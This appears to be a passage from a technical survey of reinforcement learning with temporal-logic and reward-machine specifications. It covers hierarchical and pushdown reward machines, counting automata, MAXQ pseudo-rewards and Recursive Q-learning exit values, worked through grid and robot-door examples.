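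Returns just below 1 can be misleading because of how weight is divided. Even without simulated noise, every observation outside the region halves the weight of the main branch. After ten such observations, the branch's weight is 1/1024, so missing all later deadlines loses less than 0.1% of the total weight. A policy that always misses one of these late deadlines never satisfies the formula. It can still have a higher average return than a policy that misses only the first deadline, and does so in just one run out of a hundred, because the first deadline carries half the weight and missing it that often loses about 0.5% on average.

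The experiments used five simulated environments, from a pole on a cart to a robotic hand. In each, a one-dimensional position had to go above 3 and later below −3 without leaving the range from −6 to 6. A harder version also required a return to the middle within 30 steps of visiting either target. The baselines received the robustness score as their reward, and their memory was either a window of up to 500 past observations or a recurrent neural network. On the easier version, the new machines quickly reached a 100% satisfaction rate and did better than the baselines in every environment except one, where the baselines were competitive. On the harder version, the baselines got much worse, while the new machines reached optimal or nearly optimal satisfaction rates. The baselines differed from the new machines in both reward and memory, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the gap.

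A version without the simulated noise had similar satisfaction rates but usually lower robustness, so the noise mainly led agents to keep a larger margin. All the experiments used an ordinary discount factor of 0.99 instead of the special discounting used in the theory. The list was limited to 50 entries, and any new copy that didn't fit counted as a failure. Bozkurt and colleagues say this limit is the method's main weakness for formulas with many deadlines running at once.

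In *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (September 2026), Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap compute a tube before training. The tube is a region that moves and changes size over time, and any run that stays inside it satisfies the formula. The reward at each step measures how far inside the tube the agent is. The policy needs only the current state and time, not a history or a list of clocks. Agents trained this way learned to control a wheeled robot, a cart with a pole, and a spacecraft.

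However, a tube fixes a timetable in advance. For the book task, it would set when the agent should be at each station, so a run that visited the stations in another valid order would fall outside it. When the tube is a box, the reward also adds up the margins in all dimensions, so a large margin in one can hide a violation in another. The cart did briefly leave its tube, and Jagabathula and colleagues defer hard safety guarantees to future work.

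### Monitors that pay the score at every step

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, November 2025) criticises SPECTRL for giving no reward until the end of a run, requiring the user to supply bounds such as C_u, and using a separate network output for each monitor state. The paper's quantitative monitors give the current score as the reward at every step. Scores lie between 0 and 1, "not" turns x into 1 − x, and registers store the running minimum and maximum. Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the number of monitor states grows only linearly with the length of the formula.

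Most of the memory is in the registers, though, and the combined state, as defined, contains only the environment's state and the monitor's finite state. In the printed definition, the monitor's finite state changes the same way whatever the agent does, so it can't record whether the agent has visited the cane. The policy would also need the register values, which SPECTRL includes in its state.

The register updates in their example also get the order of events wrong. One part of the formula is "a and eventually b", which requires b at the same step as a or later. The monitor takes the lower of the current score for a and the highest score for b so far, so this part scores 1 if b happens before a, but 0 if a happens before b. With cane as a and press as b, the monitor would reward visiting the press before the cane.

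Giving the score as a reward at every step can also discourage the agent from finishing. Suppose a station's score is 1 minus a tenth of the distance to it. An agent that has made paper and leather and stands one square from the table has a score of 0.9. With γ = 0.99, it can collect a total discounted reward of about 90 by staying there, while finishing the book gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Rewarding "eventually cane" at every step after the agent has visited the cane causes the same problem.

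A safety formula can override all the other scores. Once a run breaks it, the reward is fixed at zero or a negative number for the rest of the run. In the book task, an agent that touched lava could earn nothing afterwards, but it would keep the reward it had already collected.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared their quantitative monitors with yes-or-no monitors and hand-written rewards in 12 environments. They measured average task completion over all of training, so faster learning also raised the result. The quantitative monitors did better than the yes-or-no monitors in 11 environments. The largest gain was on a two-link pendulum that had to swing up to a target height, where completion rose from 5% to 95%. The difference was slight in most of the small grid worlds, and in one, Frozen Lake, the yes-or-no monitor did better, at 62% against 59%. They explain that distance measures, such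 as the number of rows and columns to the goal, are a poor guide in grids because they ignore obstacles. The hand-written rewards had the highest completion of the three in nine environments.

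## Machines that call other machines

A flat reward machine has to spell out the steps of a sub-task everywhere the task needs them. If the agent must make both a map and a book, and each uses up its own sheet of paper, the steps for making paper appear at least twice. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues avoid this repetition with hierarchies of reward machines, in which a transition in one machine can call another.

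### Calls, contexts and the stack

Each transition in a hierarchy has a machine to call and a context, which is a condition the labels must satisfy when the call starts. A transition for a single event also calls a machine, in this case a leaf machine that consists of one accepting state and returns control immediately.

The leaf has height 0. Any other machine has height 1 plus the height of the tallest machine it calls, so the book has height 2. This definition works only if no machine calls itself, directly or through other machines. If any machine fails, the whole task fails.

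The book task needs three machines. Not counting failure states, the paper machine has three states (start, has cane, finished), and the leather machine also has three. The book machine has five: start, paper made, leather made, both made, and done. From its start state, it can call either the paper or the leather machine. It then calls the other one and waits for the table.

The call to the paper machine from the start state has the context "not hide", so if cane and hide both become true on the same step, the leather machine starts. A context doesn't start a call by itself. "Not hide" is true on almost every square of the map, but the paper machine starts only when the agent also reaches the cane.

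The hierarchy keeps a call stack to record where each machine should resume. An entry lists the calling machine, the state it was in, the machine it called, the state it will enter if the call succeeds, and the contexts. Three rules determine what happens when new labels arrive:

1. If the running machine is in an accepting state and the stack isn't empty, the hierarchy removes the top entry, and the calling machine moves to the state recorded there. This repeats if that state is accepting too.
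2. If the labels satisfy the context of a call and also let the called machine take its first transition, the hierarchy adds an entry and enters the called machine. This repeats until it reaches the leaf.
3. Otherwise nothing changes.

One run of the book task looks like this:

| Label | Running machine | Its state | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | book | start | empty |
| cane | paper | has cane | book, resume at "paper made" |
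| press | book | paper made | empty |
| none | book | paper made | empty |
| hide | leather | has hide | book, resume at "both made" |
| tannery | book | both made | empty |
| table | book | done | empty |

Several rules can apply within one step. When the agent reaches the cane, the hierarchy adds an entry for paper and another for the leaf, then immediately removes the leaf's entry. When the agent reaches the press, the leaf returns, the paper machine finishes, and the book machine resumes, all before the agent's next move. If the agent walked over the hide between the cane and the press, nothing would change, because the paper machine has no transition for the hide.

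### Flattening and reuse

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine, which accepts and rejects the same traces. To build it, they replace each call with a copy of the called machine, merging the copy's start state with the calling state and its accepting state with the state where the caller resumes. They flatten machines of height 2 first and work upwards. A context applies only when a call starts, so if a called machine can return to its start state, they have to give it a second start state without the context.

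They also prove that the flat machine can be exponentially larger in the height of the hierarchy. In their example, the lowest machine waits for event a and then event b. Every machine above it calls the machine below twice in a row. Each machine has three states, so a hierarchy of height h has 3h. Flattening a machine adds two copies of the machine below, each without its first and last states, so the number of flat states Fₕ follows

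Fₕ = 3 + 2(Fₕ₋₁ − 2) = 2Fₕ₋₁ − 1, with F₁ = 3, which gives Fₕ = 2ʰ + 1.

For a height of 10, that is 1,025 flat states compared with 30 in the hierarchy. The task is long, with 1,024 events in a fixed order, but the hierarchy can describe it briefly because it is repetitive. The stack records which repetition is running. When the lowest machine is halfway through, the stack has nine entries, each recording whether its call was the first or the second, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible stacks.

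The saving comes from reusing machines, so height alone does not reduce the number of states. If every machine made just one call, a hierarchy of height h would have 2h states, while the flat machine would have two at any height. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suggest that a level is worth having when the calls to it outnumber the machines in it, but this is only a rough guide. The book machine contains four calls to two machines, yet the hierarchy has 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 states and the flat machine has 5 + 4 = 9. If paper and leather took m steps each, the hierarchy would have 5 + 2(m + 1) states and the flat machine 5 + 4(m − 1), so the hierarchy would be smaller only when m is at least four.

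### A reward for each call

Each call has its own reward, which is 1 when the called machine reaches its accepting state and 0 otherwise. The agent gets the paper machine's reward when it finishes the paper, even if it never makes the book.

At the lowest level, the agent learns one policy for each condition on events, such as "reach the cane". This policy chooses ordinary moves and gets a reward of 1 when the condition comes true. All these policies can learn from the same stored steps, because a step that fails to reach the cane may still be useful for learning to reach the press.

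Each machine above the leaf has a policy that chooses among calls. If a call takes k steps, the policy's estimate moves towards

r + γᵏ · max over next calls c′ of q(s′, u′, c′),

where r is the discounted reward during the call, s′ is the environment's state when the call ends, and u′ is the machine's new state. (The estimate also takes the current context as an input.) The factor γᵏ makes shorter calls more valuable. In the book task, the top policy has only one real decision to make, which is whether to start with paper or leather, and its reward comes three calls later instead of several dozen moves later.

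Labels determine which machine is called, even if the agent chose a different one. If the agent decides to make leather but steps on the cane first, the paper machine starts. The learning algorithm then interrupts the leather policy, switches to paper, and proceeds as if the agent had chosen paper from the beginning.

Policies at different levels learn at the same time, which can make learning unstable. Early in training, a call to the paper machine may fail only because the agent hasn't yet learned to find the cane. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues therefore store a call's outcome for the level above only if the call succeeded, so the upper level doesn't learn how often calls fail. If fetching the hide carried a one-in-ten chance of slipping into lava on some maps, the policy that chooses calls would be trained only on the successful trips. This does little harm where a trained policy can always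 avoid lava, but elsewhere it matters for the probability of satisfying the task.

The resulting policies are at best recursively optimal, meaning that each policy maximizes its own sub-task's reward, given the policies of the sub-tasks it calls. Policies learned with neural networks only approximate recursive optimality.

### Learning the hierarchy itself

In the 2023 experiments, the agent also had to learn the machines. It was given the event labels and the height of each task, and it collected traces of successful, failed and unfinished runs. A logic-based learner then searched for the smallest machine consistent with those traces. The agent started with tasks of height 1 and moved up when it performed well enough, so the learner could use finished machines as parts of taller ones. There were 13 crafting tasks, ranging up to making a cake, which had height 4.

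The machine for MilkBucket, which calls the bucket machine and then needs one more event, took 1.5 seconds to learn on average. The same learner needed 3.2 seconds for a flat version, and three other flat learners needed 17.1, 325.6 and 347.5 seconds. The two slowest methods don't search for the smallest machine, so their times are weak evidence about the benefit of hierarchy. One of them produced machines with about 13 states and 93 transitions for a task that needs 4 states and 3 transitions. The comparison with the same learner is fairer, and it shows that learning was about twice as fast with hierarchy, or less than that if the 0.9 seconds spent on the bucket machine are included.

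The book task is stronger evidence, because the hierarchical learner took about three minutes in the open grid, while learning a useful flat machine was infeasible. A larger library of machines slows learning, since the learner has more possible calls to consider. When the researchers gave it only the paper and leather machines, the time for the book task fell from 191 to 46 seconds.

Hierarchy also helped the agent find successful episodes. The agent had to collect 150 of these before it first tried to learn a machine of height 2 or more, and it could explore either with random moves or by carrying out sub-tasks it had already learned. In a four-room map with lava, random moves took 128 times as many episodes as learned sub-tasks for MilkBucket, roughly 88,600 compared with 690. That figure leaves out the worst cases, since only two of the five runs with random moves learned a machine for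 MilkBucket, and none learned one for the book. In an open grid without lava, random moves did about as well as learned sub-tasks for MilkBucket, but they took about 550 episodes for the cake, compared with 210.

Finally, the team compared handwritten hierarchies and flat machines, so that only the policies had to be learned. In the four rooms with lava, the two learned about equally fast on MilkBucket, but the hierarchy learned faster on the longer tasks, including the cake. CRM, which shares experience between the states of a flat machine, was slower because its only reward came at the end of the whole task. The hierarchy's advantage shrank on small maps, where agents often reached the goal by chance, and on maps without lava, where any order of calls eventually succeeded. In one setting the hierarchy learned later than the flat machine, because each machine in a hierarchy starts learning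 only once its own store of experience is full.

### Lifting the ban on recursion

The ban on recursion keeps the stack no taller than the hierarchy, so there are finitely many possible stacks and a flat machine always exists. Some tasks need a stack with no fixed height limit. For example, an agent may have to explore a maze, find a treasure, and return to the exit by retracing its path. After a first move to the right, the rest of the task is to do the same thing from the next square and then move left. The task contains a smaller copy of itself, and nothing limits how many copies are nested.

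Varricchione and colleagues write this task as a grammar:

- task → path, exit
- path → up path down, or down path up, or left path right, or right path left, or treasure

A pushdown reward machine can check some nested tasks with only a few states. It adds a set Γ of stack symbols and a starting symbol to the states and event labels of an ordinary reward machine. Its transition function takes the machine state u, the input σ and the top stack symbol z, and gives a new state and a string of symbols to replace z. The reward also depends on u, σ and z. The machine can make silent transitions, which change the stack without reading any input, but it must be deterministic, so a silent transition and one that reads a label are never both available.

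In the maze, the machine adds every outward move to the stack. If the agent goes right, right and up before it finds the treasure, the stack holds "up", "right", "right" from top to bottom. The agent must now move down, which removes "up", and then left twice. Any other move fails the task.

### How much of the stack to show the agent

The product process now has states ⟨s, u, ζ⟩, where ζ is the whole stack. A full policy takes all of ζ as input, while a top-k policy takes only the k symbols nearest the top. In the maze, k = 1 is enough because the top symbol identifies which move the agent should undo next.

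If an episode has n steps, each transition adds at most m symbols, and at most e silent transitions in a row can add more, then the stack never exceeds nm(e + 1) symbols. With at least two stack symbols, the number of cases a policy must distinguish for each s and u grows as

- |Γ|^(nm(e + 1)) for a full policy
- |Γ|ᵏ for a top-k policy.

With four directions and 20 steps, the maze has about 1.5 trillion possible stacks, while a top-1 policy has only five cases, an empty stack or one of four symbols on top. If Γ has only one symbol, the stack is a count, and the number of cases grows linearly with episode length.

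An agent's best possible policy can be worse when it sees only part of the stack. Varricchione and colleagues demonstrate this with a task in which the stack starts with one to five paint stains and the agent requests soap to clean them. A request for i units of soap carries a penalty of i/(i + 1), so one request for five units has a penalty of 0.83, while five requests for one unit have a total penalty of 2.5. An agent that sees only two symbols can't tell two stains from five. In the experiment, agents that saw more of the stack scored better, and only the one that saw all five symbols chose the best request every time.

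They also give a test for whether k symbols are enough. The test computes the optimal values for the full product process and compares all states that have the same s, u and top k symbols. If these states always have the same value and the same best actions, the best top-k policy is as good as the best full policy. When the stack has no limit, the designer can cap its depth at the maximum an episode allows.

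The test is stricter than it needs to be, because it requires equal values when agreement on the best actions would be enough. Two agents might be on the same square of the maze with the same top symbol, but one has three moves left to retrace and the other has five. With γ below 1 their values differ, so the maze fails the test for k = 1, although both agents should make the same move. The test also requires the transition probabilities and a solution to the full problem, possibly with those 1.5 trillion stacks. For large tasks, a designer would have to argue from the task's structure instead, as with the maze.

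### Counters instead of a stack

Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, give a machine counters instead. A transition can add a fixed amount to a counter or subtract one, and it can depend on whether each counter is zero. In their example, the agent walks around a grid of lettered squares. It sees the letter A some random number of times before that square changes to B, and it must then visit C exactly as often as it saw A. A machine with two states and one counter is enough for this task. It counts up at every A, switches state at B, counts down at every C, and gives a reward of 1 when the counter reaches zero.

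A machine with one counter can do less than a machine with a stack, because a stack can simulate a counter using one repeated symbol and a bottom marker. A machine with two counters can simulate any computer program, which is more than a machine with one stack can do. Any ordinary reward machine has an equivalent counting machine with the same number of states.

The machines stay small as tasks grow. In an office task, the agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each person who has mail, and delivers everything. This takes three states and two counters however much mail there is. A reward machine without counters needs a separate state for each combination of stage and counts. It can still express the task if episodes have a maximum length, because that limit also caps the counts. Counters and stacks therefore shorten the descriptions of time-limited tasks but don't allow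 any new ones to be expressed.

A small machine doesn't guarantee a small policy, because the policy has to take the counter values as input. Varricchione and colleagues prove that the number of combinations of these values can grow exponentially, using a task in which the agent must produce a sequence of 0s and 1s, then a marker, then the same sequence backwards. Any counting machine for this task must be in a different configuration after each possible first half, because the configuration determines which second half it accepts. There are 2ⁿ sequences of length n, so the counters need at least that many combinations of values, up to a constant factor. A full stack also has exponentially many possible contents, but a designer can show the agent just the top of the stack, while a number that encodes the whole sequence has no equivalent part to show.

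### Tests of stacks and counters

Bester and colleagues adapted CRM to counters, so that each step updates the estimates for every machine state and every counter value. The tabular version converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning. Over 40 trials per method, it needed fewer steps than CRM on a letter task similar to the example. Much of that advantage came from the set-up, in which CRM needed a separate machine and policy for each possible number of As. On a task that needed no counting, the two methods performed about equally well.

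In 2025, Varricchione and colleagues compared both types of machine on the letter task. The agent that saw only the top of the stack and the agent that used counters with shared experience performed best. Agents that used the full stack, or counters with ordinary Q-learning, improved only towards the end of training.

The mazes separated the methods more clearly. The top-1 agent solved mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 squares. The full-stack agent and the ordinary counting agent solved only the smallest, and the counting agent with shared experience solved none, because it had exponentially many counter values to update. Recording a single move could also take the counting agents a huge number of operations, because their machine stored the path as a number in base 4 but could add only fixed amounts. Episodes had a limit on real time as well as on steps, and the researchers think that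 many ended early for this reason. The result shows that counters suit this task badly, though not every task.

In another test, with continuous movement, the agent touched eight numbered balls in any order, and the machine stored whether each number was odd or even. The agent then had to touch an "odd" or an "even" ball to match each stored entry, starting from the most recent. An agent with the pushdown machine learned this on both a smaller and a larger map. An agent without the machine, whose recurrent neural network could in principle remember the list, improved only on the smaller map.

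The last environment was a delivery task in which the stack listed the types of place to visit, such as a clothing store, and the map had several places of some types. Seeing the second symbol can help in this task because the best clothing store depends on where the agent has to go next. When agents using a hierarchical learning method trained on eight deliveries, the one that saw two symbols learned faster than the one that saw only the top symbol. The researchers then trained agents on four deliveries and tested them on eight. Both hierarchical agents learned to complete the longer task consistently, and the difference in speed between them disappeared.

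## What a sub-task must know about its caller

In a hierarchy of reward machines, a policy for making paper earns its reward when the agent finishes the paper, wherever on the map that happens. The next sub-task starts from that location, so a policy can be optimal for its own sub-task and still make performance on the whole task worse.

Suppose a robot must leave a room and then walk to a goal, and each step gives a reward of -1. The near door is 3 steps from the robot and 10 from the goal. The far door is 5 steps from the robot and 2 from the goal. If "leave the room" is a sub-task with its own reward, its best policy takes the near door, and the robot needs 13 steps to reach the goal instead of the 7 it would need through the far door.

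The same thing can happen with a satisfaction probability. Suppose the map for the book task has two presses. The agent always reaches press A when it heads there, but the way from A to the hide runs past lava, and the agent survives it half the time. When it heads for press B, it gets there in 95% of runs, and the rest of the task is then safe. A policy that maximises the chance of making paper goes to A, so the agent completes the book in 50% of runs instead of 95%.

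### Two kinds of optimum

Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (1999) distinguishes two standards for such policies. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. Recursive optimality, the standard for hierarchies of reward machines, requires only that each sub-task's policy be the best for its own reward, given the policies below it. For the robot, choosing the near door is recursively optimal, while choosing the far door is hierarchically optimal.

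Even a hierarchically optimal policy can be worse than the best policy without a hierarchy. For example, a hierarchy that makes the agent finish the paper before starting the leather prevents it from interleaving the two, even when that would be quickest.

Recursive optimality doesn't even determine the total. If both doors were 3 steps away, either choice would be recursively optimal, and the totals would be 13 and 5. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* notes that many recursively optimal policies can exist, with different values depending on how the sub-tasks break ties. Dietterich's algorithms therefore break ties in a fixed order, which gives them a single policy to converge to but doesn't ensure that they choose the better door.

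Dietterich settled for the weaker standard because it lets an agent learn each sub-task without regard to where it is used. The agent can then use the same policy for making paper for both the book and the map.

### Values and pseudo-rewards in MAXQ

MAXQ splits the value of a policy along the levels of the hierarchy. Let V(a, s) be the expected reward during sub-task a when it starts in state s. Let C(i, s, a), the completion function, be the expected reward that the calling task i earns after a has ended, discounted back to the start of a. The value of calling a from i is then

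Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).

If a has its own sub-tasks, V(a, s) is the Q value of the sub-task or action that a's policy chooses in s, so the formula applies recursively down to primitive actions.

Dietterich's example is a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, where every action costs 1 and delivering the passenger earns 20. In one state the taxi needs one move to reach the passenger, one action to pick the passenger up, and eight more to deliver them. The total is 20 − 10 = 10, and MAXQ builds it from four stored numbers:

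- −1 for the move
- 0 for completing the navigation after that move
- −1 for completing "get the passenger" after the navigation
- 12 for completing the whole task after getting the passenger.

In the robot's case, the top-level values include the 10 steps that follow the near door and the 2 that follow the far one. The learner for "leave the room" does not use these values, because it maximises only the reward inside the room.

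This separation lets a sub-task ignore parts of the state. For example, the destination doesn't matter while the taxi is fetching a passenger. MAXQ depends on such savings. Without them, it would need 14,000 stored numbers for the taxi problem, while ordinary Q-learning needs 3,000. The taxi loses nothing by ignoring the destination, since fetching a given passenger always ends in the same state, with the taxi on that passenger's square and the passenger inside. The robot does lose something by ignoring parts of the state, because its room sub-task can end in two different states.

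MAXQ's remedy is the pseudo-reward, an extra number for each state in which a sub-task can end. The agent uses it only to learn that sub-task's policy. With pseudo-rewards of −10 for the near door and −2 for the far one, the totals inside the room become −13 and −7, and the robot takes the far door. In Dietterich's own example, a maze with two doors, the right values are −2 and −6, which make the recursively optimal policy the best policy overall.

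The calling task must not use values that include pseudo-rewards. If it did, it would count the last two steps twice and value the far door at −9 instead of −7. Dietterich's full algorithm, MAXQ-Q, therefore learns two completion functions for every task. One includes the pseudo-rewards and determines the task's own policy, and the other leaves them out and supplies the values for callers.

The designer still has to find the right numbers. In his experiments, Dietterich gave 0 for ending in a goal state and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for ending anywhere else. This separates success from failure, but both doors would get 0. He also describes Dean and Lin's 1995 method, which starts from guesses, solves all the sub-tasks, replaces the guesses with the resulting values, and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving everything repeatedly isn't always faster than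 solving the task without a hierarchy. In *Bayesian Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Cao and Ray treat the pseudo-rewards as uncertain and put prior probabilities on them.

A careless choice of goal states can keep the robot from ever reaching the goal, not just add a few steps to its path. Suppose the sub-task for the second room counts as complete when the robot reaches the goal or leaves by either door. This mirrors the definition for the first room, but from most squares a door is closer than the goal. The robot then walks back and forth between the rooms forever, even though both sub-tasks are following their best policies.

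### Passing exit values down

The right pseudo-reward for an exit is the exit value, the reward the agent can expect after leaving through that exit. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) makes these values an input to the sub-task's policy. The paper uses recursive Markov decision processes, whose component processes can call one another or themselves. Each component has entries and exits, and an exit works like the return value of a function. The place where one component calls another is called a box. When the called component reaches an exit, the caller continues from the matching exit of the box.

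One way to find the best policy is to treat the whole call stack κ as part of the state. The optimal value y(κ, q) at position q is

- y(κb, en) if q calls box b at entry en
- y(κ′, (b, q)) if q is an exit and b is the box on top of the stack, so that κ = κ′b
- 0 if q is an exit and the stack is empty
- max over a of [r(q, a) + Σ p(q′ | q, a)·y(κ, q′)] otherwise, where the sum runs over the next positions q′.

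If components can call themselves, there are infinitely many stacks. But the stack affects the agent's decisions only through what will follow each exit. Hahn and colleagues therefore replace it with a vector v that holds one exit value for each exit of the current component. The value x(v, q) is

- x(v′, en) if q calls box b at entry en, where v′(ex) = x(v, (b, ex)) for every exit ex of b
- v(q) if q is an exit
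- max over a of [r(q, a) + Σ p(q′ | q, a)·x(v, q′)] otherwise.

The outermost component has v = 0 because nothing follows it. Hahn and colleagues prove that solutions of the two systems give the same value at the start of a run, and that a policy optimal for the second, which does not keep the stack, is also optimal for the first.

The robot's task has an outer component that calls the room and then walks to the goal. The rest of the walk gives x(0, (room, near)) = −10 and x(0, (room, far)) = −2, so the call sets v′ = (−10, −2). Inside the room, treating the walk to each door as a single choice,

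x(v′, start) = max(−3 − 10, −5 − 2) = −7,

and the robot takes the far door. If another task calls the same room with 2 steps left after the near door and 10 after the far one, then v′ = (−2, −10) and the maximum is −5, through the near door. A single fixed policy for the room would be wrong for one of the two callers.

The correct door can also depend on a caller two levels up. Suppose the walk from the near door ends at gate A and the walk from the far door at gate B, and a larger task needs 9 more steps after B and none after A. The exit values for the room become −10 and −2 − 9 = −11. The near door now gives −13 and the far door −16, so the near door is better. The room's policy needs only the two exit values and no description of the gates or the larger task.

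The robot should take the far door whenever its exit value exceeds the near door's by more than 2. Since only the difference matters, Hahn and colleagues' algorithm, Recursive Q-learning, subtracts the lowest exit value from the whole vector and adds it back when it updates the caller's estimate. If every exit value is off by less than ε, the value of every state inside the component is also off by less than ε. In the original example the difference is 8, so each exit value could be wrong by nearly 3 without changing the robot's choice.

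### When one exit is enough

Suppose that a sub-task has a single exit and always reaches it, and that it is learned from the same rewards as the whole task. Without discounting, the expected return from a position inside it is

E[reward inside] + v.

The policy inside the sub-task can't change v, the value of whatever comes after the call, so x(v, q) = x(0, q) + v. The policy that is best when the sub-task runs alone is therefore best for every caller, and a call is worth the value of the called component plus v. Hahn and colleagues prove that the resulting equations have a unique solution, which gives an optimal policy that does not depend on the stack.

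Failure is a second exit from the sub-task, with value zero if a failed run earns nothing more. If the sub-task succeeds with probability p, and v is the value of continuing after success, the expected return is E[reward inside] + p·v. When each step carries a penalty, raising v shifts the best policy from quick and risky towards slow and safe. But if the agent earns nothing until the whole task is complete, only p·v remains, and maximising p is optimal for every positive v. So with γ = 1 and a reward only for the finished book, a policy that maximises the chance of making paper is also optimal for the book, provided that making paper always ends in the same state.

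That condition is easy to misjudge. The paper machine has one accepting state, but if the map has two presses, the agent can finish in two places, which count as two exits. If there is a step limit, the number of steps left is also part of the state, so a slow, safe way of making paper can leave too little time for the leather.

Discounting breaks the agreement even with a single exit that the agent always reaches. If the sub-task takes T steps, the return is

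E[discounted reward inside] + E[γᵀ]·v,

and T depends on the policy. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the agent can leave after 2 steps with nothing or after 10 steps with a reward of 1 on the last. On its own, the sub-task is better done slowly, for a return of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. If the exit is worth 10 to the caller, leaving quickly returns 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, while staying returns 0.39 + 0.9¹⁰ × 10 ≈ 3.9. Leaving quickly is better for any exit value above about 0.84.

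There is an exception here too, when the only reward inside the sub-task is a fixed one for succeeding. The local return and the caller's return are then both proportional to the expected value of γᵀ over successful runs, so the same policy maximizes both, though that policy may take the short route beside the lava.

A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance at every step that the whole process stops. Hahn and colleagues model this as an extra exit in every component that leads straight out through all the callers, so a component with one exit becomes a component with two. They also describe a discount that ends only the current component, through its ordinary exit. This keeps the number of exits at one, but it is a different objective, and only a small enough discount factor guarantees that runs end.

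### What an agent can learn about recursive tasks

The equations with exit values are exact, but solving them can be impossible. Hahn and colleagues' results depend on the number of exits and on whether chance is involved. All of these results assume that every policy ends the run after a finite expected number of steps.

| Setting | Result | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Several exits | No algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy's expected return exceeds a given threshold | None |
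| Several exits | An agent can learn the optimal value to within any chosen error, with high probability | Known bounds on returns and on how fast the expected stack height falls, which still hold if the transition probabilities change slightly |
| Several exits, no chance | Recursive Q-learning with a table converges to the optimal values | Learning rate of 1, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often |
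| One exit | Recursive Q-learning converges to the optimal values | Standard decreasing learning rates, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often |
| One exit | An agent can learn the optimal value efficiently, to within any chosen error | A known bound on the expected length of a run, and runs that still end if the transition probabilities change slightly |

Recursive Q-learning has no convergence guarantee in the general case, which has several exits and random transitions. The result in the second row doesn't fill this gap in practice, because its proof relies on learning the transition probabilities and then evaluating the learned model by a method that may be very slow. The impossibility result assumes unlimited recursion, so it doesn't apply to the book task. An algorithm can solve the flat version of that task exactly if the transition probabilities are known.

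In 2022, Hahn and colleagues tested Recursive Q-learning on three tasks, with ten runs per method. In a cloud-computing task, the agent could run a job whole or split it into three parts, then choose between a fast server that often crashed and a reliable one whose work could be interrupted. Recursive Q-learning quickly found the best policy, which always used the reliable server. Because exit values are real numbers and a table can't list them all, the program rounded them to the nearest 0.001.

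Another task was set in a cave with infinitely many levels, each with a single exit. The agent had to find climbing gear and then climb back through every level it had fallen down. The best policy crossed traps that might drop the agent further, and Recursive Q-learning learned to cross them. In the last task, which used a neural network, the agent had to reach the centre of a 3 × 3 grid with a sequence of moves that read the same forwards and backwards.

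Ordinary Q-learning failed to find a good policy in any of the three tests. It treated calls and returns as normal steps and had no record of the stack, so these tests show that the agent needs information about its callers. They don't compare exit values with other ways of providing that information, such as showing the agent the top few symbols of the stack.

### Potentials inside a sub-task

A designer may want to guide the agent through a sub-task with a potential Φ. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards from the start of the sub-task to an exit add up to Φ(exit) − Φ(start), by the same cancellation as over a whole run. The robot's learner therefore compares

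−3 + Φ(near) with −5 + Φ(far).

A potential that is not zero at the exits acts as a pseudo-reward, even if the designer did not intend one. For the caller that should use the near door, 2 steps remain after that door and 10 after the far one. If the potential is 0 at the near door and 4 at the far door, the learner compares −3 for the near door with −1 for the far door. It chooses the far door, and the robot walks 15 steps instead of 5.

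A single potential for the whole task can cause this bias too, although it cancels over a complete run. If the room has its own learner, that learner's return ends at the door, so it includes the shaping reward gained by reaching the door but not the later shaping rewards that cancel it. Grześ's rule that the final potential must be zero, which he gave for whole runs, then has to apply at every exit. With zero potential at the exits, the room keeps its own best policy, which for the original caller is still the near door with its 13 steps. Non-zero exit potentials improve the choice only if they differ between exits by about as much as the exit values do.

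A calling task that compares its sub-tasks by their shaped values can choose the wrong one, even if the potentials are zero at the exits. A sub-task's shaped value is its true value minus its potential at the start, and that potential differs from one sub-task to another. Suppose the agent can make paper from cane in 10 steps or from bark in 12, and the starting potentials are −2 and −8. The shaped values are −10 + 2 = −8 for cane and −12 + 8 = −4 for bark, so the caller would choose bark, although it takes longer. The caller should compare unshaped values, just as MAXQ-Q leaves pseudo-rewards out of the values its calling tasks use.

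Gao and Toni, in *Potential Based Reward Shaping for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2015), added potential-based shaping to MAXQ-0, the simpler of Dietterich's two algorithms. They prove that the result, PBRS-MAXQ-0, converges under certain conditions. For MAXQ-0 itself, Dietterich's proof that it reaches a recursively optimal policy requires that

- all pseudo-rewards are zero
- either γ is below 1, or every deterministic policy has some chance of ending the task from any state
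- the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum
- the estimated values stay bounded
- the agent keeps trying every action, becomes greedy in the long run, and breaks ties in a fixed order.

A local potential that stays non-zero at an exit is in effect a pseudo-reward, so it conflicts with the first of these. In Gao and Toni's experiments, PBRS-MAXQ-0 did significantly better than MAXQ-0 when the potentials were good, and it could still converge when they were misleading.

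### A separate sub-task for each exit

The designer can also handle several exits by splitting the sub-task, replacing "leave the room" with "leave by the near door" and "leave by the far door". Each new sub-task has a single exit, and the caller compares 3 + 10 with 5 + 2.

In *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, a July 2026 preprint, Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues use sub-tasks of this kind in a building of identical rooms. They define one sub-task for leaving a room by each of its sides and one for reaching the goal. Their algorithm, HBPI-UCRL, learns the sub-tasks and how to choose between them at the same time.

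They prove that the algorithm works if two conditions hold. The more important one limits how far the end states of a sub-task can shift when its policy is slightly worse than the best:

‖P_π − P_π*‖₁ ≤ 2·|V_π − V_π*|.

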